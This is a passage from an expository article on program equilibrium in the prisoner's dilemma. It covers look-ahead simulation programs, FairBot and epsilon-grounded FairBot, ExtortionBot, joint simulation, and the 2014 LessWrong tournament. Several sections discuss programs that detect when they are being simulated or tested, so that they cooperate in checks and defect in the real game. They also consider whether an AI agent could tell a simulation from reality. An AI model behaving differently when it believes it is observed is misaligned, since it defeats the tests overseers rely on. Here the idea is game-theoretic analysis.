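In the grim trigger column, defecting in the final round raises the score from 300 to 302, which starts the chain of ever-earlier defections. In the look-ahead column, the same change lowers the score by 7 points, so the chain does not start.

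The look-ahead program also scores higher by punishing in advance than by ignoring a later defection it has found. Against grim trigger with a final defection, it gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points from the last three rounds, while cooperating to the end would give it 3 + 3 + 0 = 6.

### Why the check comes in round 98

If m rounds remain after a defection, grim trigger's threat of retaliation is enough by itself when

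m(R − P) ≥ T − R.

With the standard payoffs, one remaining round is barely enough to deter defection, because a player who defects in round 99 gains 2 points and then loses them in round 100.

The timing of the check therefore matters. Suppose the program waits until round 99 and then checks only round 100. An opponent can defect in round 99 but be set to cooperate in round 100 if both players have cooperated until then. This opponent passes the check and finishes with 300. It gains nothing by defecting, so the program is still an equilibrium against itself, but a weak one, because the opponent can reduce the program's score to 295 without lowering its own.

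The program can remove this tie by checking rounds 99 and 100 during round 98. A player that defects in round 98 then faces two rounds of retaliation and loses more than it gains, and the check detects any later defection. For other payoffs, the program should check all the remaining rounds when m rounds remain after the current one, where m is a whole number greater than (T − R)/(R − P).

The argument therefore concerns only the last three rounds. It works for a match of three rounds, where the program makes its check at the start, and for a match of a million. In a match of two rounds, the program can check round 2 from round 1, but defecting in round 1 then gains only as much as it loses. In a match of one round, the program has no earlier move it could use to punish a defection.

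The same approach works when the length is uncertain but has a known maximum. In the earlier example, where a match continues with probability 0.99 but always stops at round 1,000, a player who defects against grim trigger in round 999 gains 2 points and loses an expected 1.98, so retaliation is slightly too weak to deter defection. In round 998 the expected loss is 3.94, which is enough to deter it. A look-ahead program that checks rounds 999 and 1,000 from round 998 is therefore an equilibrium against itself. If there is no maximum and the continuation probability is at least 1/2, grim trigger needs no check.

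Checking much earlier would make the program do worse against opponents that plan to defect at the end. If it looked at round 100 from round 1, it would defect immediately against grim trigger with a final defection, and both programs would then defect for the rest of the match. It would score 104, compared with 298 for the posted program. One entry in the 2014 contest did look at the last round from the beginning.

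A program that checks only the next round does slightly better than the posted program. In round 98 it looks only at round 99, and in round 99 it looks only at round 100. Against grim trigger with a final defection, it cooperates through round 98, defects in round 99 and scores 294 + 5 + 1 = 300, while the opponent gets 295. This version is also an equilibrium against itself, and an opponent still cannot score 300 against it without cooperating throughout. If an opponent plans to defect in round 99, the check in round 98 detects this before the opponent can make the break-even defection.

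### What cooperative equilibria have in common

The entrant who posted the program thought many cooperative equilibria of this kind existed, and that all of them would punish both past defections and those found in simulated future rounds. For deterministic programs, a short argument supports this at both the start and the end of the match.

Suppose a self-cooperating program never runs its opponent in round 100 on a history of full cooperation, either directly or through a chain of other runs. If one copy is changed to defect on that history and behave as before on every other, the unchanged program cannot detect the difference, so it cooperates in all 100 rounds and the changed copy scores 302. An equilibrium program must therefore run its opponent in round 100 on that history, directly or indirectly. It must do so before round 100, because if it waited until then, its copy would be making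 the same check and neither would finish.

In round 1 the position is reversed, because a program can't look ahead from an earlier round but can respond to a defection afterwards. If two copies simulate each other's round-1 moves during round 1, they again fall into a regress. If a program didn't respond to a first-round defection, an opponent could defect once and keep the 2 points. In the rounds between the first and last, a program can either look ahead or respond afterwards.

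Look-ahead programs can cooperate with one another even if they aren't identical. Suppose each of two programs cooperates unless someone has already defected or it finds a defection when it runs the other in a later round on a history of full cooperation. In round 100, the last round, both cooperate after 99 cooperative rounds because there is no later round to check. In round 99, any check of round 100 finds cooperation, so both cooperate again. The same reasoning works back to round 1. The programs can check different rounds and be written differently, as long as the runs finish in time. Tennenholtz's program compares texts, so it cooperates only with a program whose text is identical to its own.

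Simulation also lets a self-cooperating program exploit unconditional cooperators, which a program restricted to past moves cannot do without risking defection against its copy. For example, a designer could have the program test its opponent in round 1 by simulating the opponent's move in round 2, given a history in which the program defected in round 1 and the opponent cooperated. If the opponent would still cooperate, it fails the test, and the program defects in every round. The program scores 500 against an unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with its copy, which passes the test by defecting in the simulation. The test does not affect the equilibrium, since an opponent that fails it can score at most 100. But one simulation is weak evidence that an opponent never retaliates. Against an opponent that overlooks one defection and then defects for good, the program with the test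 scores 108 instead of 300.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that a simulated opponent moves as it would in the match, apart from fresh random draws, so the opponent cannot follow one plan in the check and another in the match. An opponent that can detect when another program is simulating it can cooperate in the check and defect in round 100. It then scores 302 to the look-ahead program's 297, and the equilibrium fails.

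If the opponent receives only the past moves and the program it is playing against, then after 99 cooperative rounds it gets the same inputs in a simulated round 100 as in the real one. A program that can also measure time, or test how deeply its own simulations can go, may be able to distinguish the two. Software faults can create differences too. An entrant testing the 2014 contest's code found that when one time limit ran inside another, the wrong one could take effect, so a program could behave differently in a simulation than in the match.

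Time also matters because an opponent can simulate earlier rounds as well as later ones. Suppose that in round 99 it runs the look-ahead program in round 98, which runs the opponent in round 99, and so on. The regress returns, and only the time limit stops it, at which point the look-ahead program defects. Defecting at the time limit prevents an opponent from escaping the check by stalling, but it also penalizes a slow opponent that would have cooperated. The slow opponent can get at most 293. If it retaliates, the look-ahead program gets 298, 2 fewer than if the program had waited for the answer.

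The program can deter defection even if it checks only some of the time. Suppose it checks with probability c and otherwise cooperates in round 98 as if it had found nothing. A program that always defects in round 100 expects 11 − 9c points from the last three rounds, so it gains nothing if c is at least 2/9. But an opponent that defects with only a small probability p is harder to deter. It gains 2 points with probability p and loses about 7 with probability cp, so c has to be at least 2/7, or about 29%. Two copies of the program still cooperate in every round, whether or not they check.

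In a discussion of *A note on the compatibility of different robust program equilibria*, a commenter doubted that two players would often know each other's strategies perfectly, and predicted that unequal computing power or some ability to disguise a program would easily lead to mutual defection. Disguise is the greater danger for the look-ahead program. Its two short runs need little computing power when the opponent is simple, but the check is worthless if the opponent can reliably fake its move in round 100.

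tetronian2, who organised the 2014 contest, described simulations as a "precious resource". The look-ahead program needs only two of them because it asks about two particular histories. It does not have to work out what kind of program it is playing.

### Always-defect is still an equilibrium

Another entrant in the 2014 contest argued that always-defect is an equilibrium in the ordinary game with a fixed number of rounds, but not when programs can simulate each other. tetronian2 had also expected the usual equilibrium not to apply, which was one reason for keeping the length at exactly 100 rounds.

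The claim about always-defect is wrong, and its proponent later conceded this. Always-defect makes the same move whatever its opponent does, so simulating it gives an opponent no useful information, and an opponent that cooperates with it still loses a point each time. Simulation lets programs reward cooperative opponents, but always-defect never simulates.

The entrant meant that other equilibria now give both players more. This is true, and it is the main change that simulation makes when the length is known. Without simulation, every equilibrium gave each player 100 points. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which two look-ahead programs get 300 each, while always-defect is still in equilibrium with itself at 100.

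Giving players more information than simulation provides would not necessarily remove the uncooperative equilibrium either. Duclaux and colleagues enumerated the equilibria of a single-round dilemma in which players chose from eight programs that could read each other's code. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the full set. In 16 of these, both players cooperate for certain; in one, they both cooperate with probability 11/18; and in the other four, they never cooperate. Both players can reach full cooperation by using DupocBot, a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but its availability gives a player no reason to stop defecting against a defector.

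The dispute also covered tournaments. If programs do not play their copies and everyone else enters always-defect, a designer who switches from always-defect to the look-ahead program loses a point in every match. The look-ahead program's proponent suggested making each program also play a match against itself. With eleven entrants, the only look-ahead program would then score 10 × 99 + 300 = 1,290 points, while always-defect would score 1,100 in its place. It would therefore no longer be an equilibrium for everyone to enter always-defect, although always-defect would still be a best reply to itself in a two-player match.

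### ExtortionBot and WeakBot

Simulation also makes very unequal equilibria possible. In the same exchange, the critic of the claim about always-defect described two programs:

- **ExtortionBot** defects for the first 80 rounds. It cooperates in the last 20 if its opponent cooperated in all of the first 80, and otherwise keeps defecting.
- **WeakBot** always defects in the last 20 rounds. It cooperates in the first 80 if it finds by simulation that this will make its opponent cooperate in the last 20, and otherwise defects throughout.

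When they meet, ExtortionBot gets 80 × 5 = 400 points from the first part of the match and nothing from the second. WeakBot gets nothing from the first part and 20 × 5 = 100 from the second.

ExtortionBot and WeakBot are best replies to each other, so neither designer can do better by changing programs. An opponent of ExtortionBot gets at most 100 whether it cooperates throughout the first 80 rounds or defects in any of them, because if it defects there, it faces defection for the whole match. An opponent of WeakBot gets WeakBot's cooperation in the first 80 rounds only if it would cooperate in the last 20. It can then get at most 400, compared with at most 100 otherwise.

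WeakBot gains nothing by accepting this arrangement, since always-defect would also score 100 against ExtortionBot. But ExtortionBot's designer could make acceptance worthwhile by shortening the first part to 79 rounds. If WeakBot uses the same schedule, it gets 105 points and ExtortionBot gets 395. WeakBot would score at least 5 points less by refusing.

ExtortionBot does no better than always-defect against its own copy. Both copies defect for 80 rounds, so neither earns the other's cooperation, and they finish with 100 each. They are still in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 100 against ExtortionBot. Two copies of WeakBot also get 100 each, but they are not in equilibrium, because a player who switched from WeakBot to ExtortionBot would get 400. ExtortionBot scores well only against programs that give in. It gets only 104 against the look-ahead program, which defects from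 round 2 onward.

### Do symmetry and efficiency single out cooperation?

The critic used ExtortionBot and WeakBot to challenge the idea of a "max-payoff" equilibrium, since ExtortionBot gets more against WeakBot than it could from mutual cooperation. The other entrant replied that choosing between equilibria is a bargaining problem between players in identical positions. Standard solutions to such problems are symmetric (both players get the same payoff) and efficient (neither can get more without the other getting less).

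Efficiency rules out always-defect against itself, because mutual cooperation would give both players 300 instead of 100. It also rules out ExtortionBot against WeakBot, although ExtortionBot would score lower under mutual cooperation. If one player defects and the other cooperates for 50 rounds, and then both cooperate for 50, the first player gets 250 + 150 = 400, the same as ExtortionBot, and the second gets 150, compared with WeakBot's 100.

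But requiring efficiency still allows many unequal outcomes. Ann and Bob could each submit a program that follows this 50-round schedule, defects forever after any departure from it, and checks in round 98 that the other will cooperate in rounds 99 and 100. Bob gets 150 by following the schedule. He gets at most 100 if he defects in round 1, and at most 148 if he waits until round 98 to defect. Ann also loses by departing from the schedule, so the programs form an equilibrium.

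More generally, if Ann takes advantage of Bob for j rounds before both begin to cooperate, she gets 300 + 2j and he gets 300 − 3j. The same construction works for every j up to 66, when she gets 432 and he gets 102. At j = 67 he would get 99 and would do better to defect throughout. All of these outcomes are efficient, since Ann could give Bob more only by accepting less herself.

The folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will choose, and *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls this a weak point. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other and share a source of randomness, so simulation does not in general narrow the range of equilibria.

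If both players submit the same deterministic program, the two copies make the same move in round 1. They then have the same history before round 2, so they make the same move again, and this continues in every later round. Each player gets either 3 or 1 per round, for a total between 100 and 300, and only cooperation in all 100 rounds gives 300. Full cooperation is therefore the only outcome that is both symmetric and efficient, but these two conditions don't determine which look-ahead program the players use.

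It is less certain that designers would follow these criteria. The definition of equilibrium doesn't require them to prefer symmetric outcomes, and a designer who could credibly announce ExtortionBot first might well try it. But designers who choose independently need some way to decide who takes which part in an unequal equilibrium. If both choose ExtortionBot or both choose WeakBot, they get 100 each. Designers who choose look-ahead programs don't have this problem, and they don't need to agree on the exact round for the check.

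Choosing a look-ahead program also risks little, since it scores only one point less against always-defect than always-defect would. As in the earlier grim trigger example, a chance of just over 0.5% of meeting another look-ahead program is enough to justify the risk.

A further check can remove that one-point loss. In round 1, the program simulates its opponent's round 2 move after one cooperative round, and defects if that move is to defect. It then scores 100 against always-defect, as much as always-defect scores against itself. Two copies still cooperate throughout, because simulating round 2 involves no further simulation. This version remains an equilibrium against itself, since an opponent that fails the new check can get no more than 100. It also has an advantage over always-defect in a population containing both programs, because it does equally well against always-defect and gets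 300 against a copy of itself.

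## Simulation in a single round and its link to repeated play

The look-ahead program's method fails in a single-round dilemma because there is no later round to simulate. To cooperate with its copy there, a program must either end the infinite regress another way or avoid simulation.

### Comparing texts and searching for proofs

Tennenholtz's program is usually called CliqueBot, a name Barasz and colleagues chose because the program cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. They credit earlier versions to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee.

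In practice two designers could easily write different texts. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld imagines one program that cooperates if the two texts are equal and otherwise defects, and another that defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. The two rules are equivalent, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. A single extra space would have the same effect. Designers who can talk beforehand can agree on a text. A designer could also give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but would have to choose them in advance, and every program on the list would have to cooperate in return. The test for equilibrium against oneself doesn't detect this fragility, because the partner in that test is an exact copy.

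FairBot, which appeared earlier under the name DupocBot, cooperates if it can prove from the two programs' code that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their rule. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system can prove a statement if it can prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true. A proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy would make FairBot cooperate, so such a proof exists, and both copies find it. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, but it may be unable to prove that an opaque opponent will cooperate.

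### Cooperating occasionally without simulating

Oesterheld ends the chain of simulations with chance. The program, ε-grounded FairBot, has two rules:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and make the same move.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.01. Ann's copy draws a random number, and 99% of the time it runs Bob's copy. That run draws its own number and, 99% of the time, runs Ann's copy again. Eventually, one of the runs hits the 1% chance and cooperates. The run that started it copies this move, and so does each earlier run, back to Ann's original copy. Bob's copy also cooperates, through a separate chain of runs. Neither chain can produce a defection, so both programs cooperate with certainty.

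Let N be the expected number of runs in a chain, counting the original program. The original is one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a chain just like its own, so

N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, each chain takes 100 runs on average. The chance of a chain taking more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so about 0.7% of chains take more than 500. Chains end with probability 1 as long as at least one of the two programs has a positive ε, but if only one does, they are about twice as long.

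Because the program occasionally cooperates unconditionally, always-defect can exploit it. Always-defect scores 1 + 4ε against the program, which scores 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the scores are 1.04 and 0.99. These equal the per-round averages in a 100-round match between always-defect and tit-for-tat, where the totals are 104 and 99.

### When the program is a best reply to its copy

Consider any opponent that finishes running, and let q be the probability that it cooperates with the program. The opponent may read code or run simulations of its own, but only q affects the result. The program then cooperates with probability

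a = ε + (1 − ε)q.

The simulation and the actual move use separate random draws, so the two programs' moves are independent. The opponent's expected score is

3qa + 5(1 − q)a + (1 − q)(1 − a) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

This equals 3 when q = 1. As a function of q it is a parabola that opens downwards, so no smaller q gives a higher score as long as the slope at q = 1 is not negative. The slope there is 1 − 3ε, and the program is therefore an equilibrium against itself exactly when

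0 < ε ≤ 1/3.

An opponent that defects with a small probability d gains 2 points with probability d. But the program detects and copies a defection with probability (1 − ε)d, and the opponent then loses 3 points. The deviation therefore does not raise the opponent's expected score if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which means ε is at most 1/3.

| ε | Always-defect's score | Most profitable probability of cooperating | Score from that probability |
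|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 5/6 | 3.017 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1/2 | 3.125 |

Against the simulating strategy, always-defect does no better than a copy of that strategy until ε exceeds 1/2, but an opponent can profit by defecting some of the time when ε is between 1/3 and 1/2. Tit-for-tat is likewise vulnerable to occasional but not constant defection when the continuation probability δ is between 1/2 and 2/3. Substituting 1 − ε for δ gives the same thresholds.

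The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which reduce the gain from exploiting a cooperator to 1 point and make the limit 2/3. Oesterheld also proves that ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium, although the first uses simulation and the second uses logic. FairBot can prove that its own cooperation would make ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, and Löb's theorem then applies as it does between two FairBots. CliqueBot would defect against both programs.

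### The conflicting claim about NicerBot

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a program called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε greater than its opponent's, and states that it is not a best reply to itself. This appears to contradict the result above because other descriptions of NicerBot give it the same rule as ε-grounded FairBot, but the post uses a different rule.

If the program simply adds ε to q, up to a maximum of 1, an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε and still get certain cooperation. It then scores

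3(1 − ε) + 5ε = 3 + 2ε,

which is more than a copy gets for any positive ε. The program forgives the first ε of defection completely. Under Oesterheld's rule the addition is ε(1 − q), which shrinks to nothing as q approaches 1, so even the rarest defection makes the program less cooperative.

With ε = 0.01, an opponent that defects 1% of the time scores 3.02 against the additive version and about 2.99 against Oesterheld's. The claim is therefore correct for the additive version and wrong for Oesterheld's if ε is at most 1/3.

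### An imaginary repeated game

The thresholds coincide because the chain of simulations works like a repeated match in reverse. The deepest run, which is the last to start, corresponds to the first round. It cooperates without information about its opponent, as tit-for-tat does at the start of a match. Each run above it copies the move returned by the run below. The original program corresponds to the last round, and only its move earns points.

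A game in which only the last round counts can resemble one in which every round counts. The chain contains exactly k runs with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹. In a repeated match with δ = 1 − ε, the players reach round k with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹. These weights differ only by the factor ε, so a score of 300 over an expected 100 rounds becomes a score of 3 in the single round.

Defection does not spread backwards from the last round because no run can detect how many runs are above it. A program therefore cannot defect only in the real game, since it cannot distinguish that game from a simulation. Similarly, players in a match of uncertain length with no maximum cannot know in advance which round is the last.

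The correspondence is exact for how often each player cooperates, but not always for scores, because Ann's and Bob's programs run separate chains. At δ = 0.6, an opponent that alternates between defection and cooperation averages 3.125 points per round against tit-for-tat, since it always defects when tit-for-tat cooperates. At ε = 0.4, no opponent can average more than 3.017 against ε-grounded FairBot, because the separate random draws prevent it from timing its defections this way. Cooper and colleagues show that scores match exactly when payoffs are additively separable, which in a prisoner's dilemma means that defection gains the same amount whatever the other player does. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, but 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not. The thresholds for the program and for tit-for-tat agree in both cases.

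Oesterheld generalises the method to other strategies. The program makes the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and responds as the strategy would. This works for a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. It does not work for grim trigger, because the program has access to only one earlier move. It also fails for win-stay lose-shift, which needs the player's own previous move as well.

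Proof-based programs are less closely linked to repeated play. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* restates FairBot's rule in terms of betrayal, which means defecting against someone who provably cooperates. A fair program defects only if its opponent might betray it. An opponent that provably cooperates can't betray it, so the program cooperates. Fair programs therefore never betray anyone, and two of them can cooperate with each other. A commenter who reads the proofs as information about earlier days finds the original FairBot closer to a strategy that never forgives a defection than to tit-for-tat.

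### Why several simulations can run forever

Oesterheld's program works because each run starts at most one other. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol play a three-player game, and each submits a program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. If h is the probability that a run ever finishes, then

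h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, h is about 1%, so about 99% of the time a program would never produce a move. Cooper and colleagues show more generally that programs of this type risk running forever whenever each run starts more than one other run on average.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to support cooperation. Cooper and colleagues show that it is enough for ε up to 1/3 in a three-player dilemma where each cooperator gives everybody 1 point and each defector keeps 2. But simulating one opponent fails if the players have to punish a particular defector, because Ann may see Carol defect in a simulation without being able to tell whether Carol defected first or was punishing Bob.

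A second simulation can matter with two players as well. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Ann has 3 points and can keep them or send them to Bob, which doubles them to 6. Bob can be fair, returning 4 and keeping 2, or greedy, keeping all 6. Suppose Ann's program runs Bob's program once and sends the points if it is fair in the simulation. If Bob's program is greedy with probability g, he expects

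(1 − g)(2 + 4g) = 2 + 2g − 4g²,

so a little greed pays. If Ann's program runs Bob's twice and insists on fairness both times, he expects

(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is never more than 2. Two runs are safe here only because Bob's program has no need to simulate Ann's.

### Shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program determine its place in the imaginary match before it simulates anyone. Suppose all the programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shorter versions of the list.

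For example, let ε = 0.2 and let the list begin 0.61, 0.85, 0.34, 0.07. The first number below ε is the fourth, 0.07, so the program is in round 4 of the imaginary match. It runs all the programs with the list starting at 0.07 to get the moves for round 1, at 0.34 for round 2, and at 0.85 for round 3. Each run is at an earlier round than the program that starts it, so the chain has to end. The program also has a complete record of earlier moves, so it can play grim trigger.

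Many of these runs are repeats, and for small ε the expected number of runs is infinite even though the program always finishes. Storing each result the first time it is computed removes the repeats and makes the expected running time finite.

Programs may also have private random numbers, which could make their moves in the simulation differ from their moves in the game. Cooper and colleagues' programs therefore record a special symbol whenever a simulated program uses its private numbers, and they can punish this as they would a defection.

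With this design, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for single-round games with any number of players. If ε is small enough, programs can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players must average more than 1. Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so does an arrangement in which Ann averages 4.3 and Bob 1.05. Always-defect remains an equilibrium against itself because, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, any equilibrium of the original game remains one if the players submit programs that always make the equilibrium moves.

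The theorem fails if each program has only its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who each get 10 gold pieces if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. One lawyer alone does nothing to a defector, so the other two pirates have to hire lawyers together to punish one.

With a shared list of random numbers, the other two pirates see the same simulated defection and respond together. Without one, the first pirate can defect three-quarters of the time, using its random numbers so that all the simulations in any one chain agree. Each of the others then independently detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If the others punish it by defecting instead, it still averages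 about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that always finish and are limited to simulating one another cannot sustain full cooperation in this game.

This is mainly a problem of coordinating punishment. When payoffs are additively separable, the size of a punishment does not depend on whether others punish at the same time, and Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem without shared randomness. Mutual cooperation in a two-player dilemma with the standard payoffs does not require the theorem, because Oesterheld's original program already achieves it.

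### Joint simulation

Another approach is to let both players watch the same simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that runs both players in a simulated copy of the game and shows them the result before they move.

A single simulation achieves nothing if the simulated agents cannot run simulations themselves. Agents who have watched a simulation can then infer that they are in the real game, where they have no later move to worry about, so they defect. Simulation therefore has to be available inside every simulation too. To prevent an endless chain, each request for a simulation fails with a small probability, say 1%, and agents whose request fails have to move without seeing one.

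Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to a repeated match whose continuation probability is the probability p that the device simulates. Any pair of strategies earns the same average payoffs in both. Unlike Oesterheld's program, joint simulation preserves the timing of the two players' moves, because the players share one chain. The full folk theorem for repeated games therefore holds in this game for any number of players.

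The reasoning is also simple from an agent's own point of view. However many simulations it has watched, its chance of being in the real game is 1 − p. Suppose both agents use grim trigger and cooperate unless a simulation shows a defection. If the agent is real, defection gains it 2 points. If it is in a simulation, its defection sets off defection at every level above, and its real score falls from 3 to 1. Defection does not pay if

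2(1 − p) ≤ 2p,

or p ≥ 1/2, which is grim trigger's usual threshold.

As in repeated play, some equilibria are very unequal. One player might demand the right to exploit the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, and enforce this with grim trigger. Kovarik and colleagues expect such outcomes to be less of a problem in practice, because players would have to agree to use the device and would presumably refuse if they expected it to leave them worse off. Such refusals would rule out arrangements that are worse for either player than mutual defection, but not those that give one player nearly all the benefit.

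A fixed limit on the number of simulations brings back the problem of repeated games with a known length. Suppose the device runs each requested simulation with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three. Agents who have watched three know they are in the real game, so they defect. Backward induction then rules out cooperation at every other level. A similar problem affects Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that designers could build a shared random list by combining numbers hidden in their programs. A finite list implies a last possible round, and a program that could identify that round would defect there. They hope that long enough lists would make this impractical to exploit.

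### The cost of running an opponent

All these results assume that simulating an opponent does not reduce a program's score. If each simulation instead deducts c points, however small c is, a copy of ε-grounded FairBot is no longer a best reply to it. A program that always cooperates scores 3 against ε-grounded FairBot, while a copy scores less on average because it loses points for simulating. The look-ahead program has the same problem, since an unconditional cooperator scores 300 against it without losing points for the two runs.

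Unconditional cooperation is not stable either, because always-defect scores 5 against it. A modelling cost therefore removes the tie that made these cooperative programs equilibria, but it does not affect always-defect, which never simulates.

A random choice between programs can restore most of the lost cooperation. This requires PrudentBot, a proof-based program from Barasz and colleagues that cooperates only if it can prove two things: that its opponent cooperates with it, and that the same opponent would defect against always-defect. PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. Suppose FairBot costs c to run and PrudentBot, which reasons one level deeper, costs 2c. Let each designer choose as follows:

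| Program | Probability | Probability when c = 0.06 | Expected score when c = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | c/2 | 3% | 2.94 |
| PrudentBot | c/3 | 2% | 2.94 |
| FairBot | 1 − 5c/6 | 95% | 2.94 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0% | 1.12 |

Unconditional cooperators lose no points to checking, but they lose 3 points whenever they meet PrudentBot. PrudentBot loses points on an extra check and gains them back from unconditional cooperators. The mixture's probabilities balance these gains and losses, so all three programs expect 3 − c points. As long as c is below 2/3, a designer who switches to always-defect does worse, so the mixture is an equilibrium against itself among these four programs, though none of the three programs in it is an equilibrium against itself on its own.

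*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies a simpler case, in which one player can pay to learn the other's move and then always makes the best reply to it. This option is worthless in the prisoner's dilemma because the best reply to either move is to defect. Simulation supports cooperation only if the simulating program is committed to rewarding a cooperator it could exploit.

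The option to check does have value in the game where Ann can send points to Bob. If Ann always checked, Bob would always be fair, and she could save the cost c by not checking. In equilibrium she checks two-thirds of the time, and Bob is greedy with probability c/3. At a cost of 0.06, he is greedy only 2% of the time. As with the mixture of programs, a small cost leads to a small amount of exploitation rather than a collapse of cooperation.

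The outcome also depends on whether simulation reveals a program's exact move or only its probabilities, a distinction made in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). If Ann could learn only the probabilities, and at no cost, Bob could submit a program that is fair slightly more than three-quarters of the time. Ann would still do better by sending the points, and Bob would average almost 3 instead of 2.

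### Tests that an opponent can detect

An opponent may also cooperate only when it is being tested. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid long chains of simulation by running the opponent against a program that always cooperates. The tester then cooperates in the game if the opponent cooperated in the test. ε-grounded FairBot passes this test, but an opponent that examines the program it is facing can recognise the test program and cooperate only with it. The post concludes that an opponent can detect any test that replaces the tester with a naive program.

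ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by running the opponent against itself. As with the look-ahead program's check, the opponent then receives the same inputs in the simulation as in the real game. This also explains why the chain is hard to eliminate. A test partner simple enough to end it immediately is usually simple enough for an opponent to recognise.

Kovarik and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to building a simulation that an AI agent cannot tell from the real world, because the agent receives its surroundings as data that a simulation can reproduce. In practice, the difficulty depends on the task. Suppose Alice and Bob want to make matching donations to a charity and give their programs to a trusted third party, who runs both in isolation and pays the amounts they choose. The programs receive nothing from outside, so they cannot identify the real run. If they had to pay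 through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems to simulate them. A programming contest is much closer to the first case.

The second attempt at the failed solution uses a tester that reads the opponent's code, replaces every simulation of the tester with the answer "cooperate", and checks whether the opponent could still defect. This identifies ε-grounded FairBot as safe without nested runs. But the tester can't recognise its own copy, which contains no simulation to replace, so two copies defect against each other. The author found no fix that excluded exploitative programs.

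### Programs that run out of time

Two programs that would otherwise cooperate can fail to do so because one runs out of time. The same post describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies its move, or defects if it gets no answer. BudgetBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if the chain of simulations ends soon enough. If one second allows 200 runs of ε-grounded FairBot and ε = 0.01, the chain is too long about 13% of the time, and BudgetBot defects.

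A larger ε makes such failures much rarer. At ε = 0.1 the chain averages ten runs, and the chance of exceeding 200 is less than one in a billion. The program is still an equilibrium against itself, but always-defect now scores 1.4 against it instead of 1.04. The best ε therefore depends on the time limit and on how many defectors the program is likely to meet.

A commenter on the post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it could pass on to any simulation it starts. This would guarantee that every chain of simulations ends. But if a program can see how much of the allowance it has, it can recognise the real game by its full allowance, then cooperate in simulations and defect when its move counts. The organiser would have to hide the allowance from the programs, or vary it enough that they couldn't tell from the amount which run is real.

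## The 2014 tournament in which programs could run their opponents

In August 2014, tetronian2 invited readers of the online forum LessWrong to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each program could run its opponent before moving. Every match lasted exactly 100 rounds, so the entries faced the same problem as the look-ahead program. Eight of the eleven programs, including every one that ever finished first, always cooperated with their own copies. But the rules rewarded programs for finishing ahead of their rivals, and one of the two joint winners is not an equilibrium against itself.

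### The rules

The first notice of the contest appeared in *Open thread, July 21-27, 2014* (polymathwannabe, 2014), a general discussion page. It promised access to the opponent's source code, but a reader found that the draft software only let programs run each other. tetronian2 agreed to correct the wording and later described the restriction as deliberate. The final rules were:

- Each match had 100 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
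- A program had five seconds to choose each move, and defected if it ran out of time.
- It could run its opponent on any history, but could not read the opponent's code.
- In each stage, every program played every other program once. No program played a copy of itself.
- The lower-scoring half then dropped out, and the rest began the next stage from zero.
- This went on until one program remained or the survivors tied.

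Entries had to be in Haskell, a programming language that makes it easy to restrict what a program can do. tetronian2 offered to translate for people who could only describe their program in words.

The organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times and ranked the entries by how often they finished first. A commenter in polymathwannabe's thread had recommended repeating the contest because luck seemed to have decided the previous year's. Repetition averages out the programs' random moves, but the same eleven programs played in every run, so adding or removing an entry could have changed the order in all 1,000.

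### How the entries decided

Three entries never simulated their opponents. DefectBot, which James Miller submitted publicly, always defected. SimHatingTitForTat played tit-for-tat but defected against any opponent that had departed from tit-for-tat in an earlier round. Its author wanted to punish programs that used simulation to exploit it. AnderBot was similar to tit-for-tat but occasionally defected at random.

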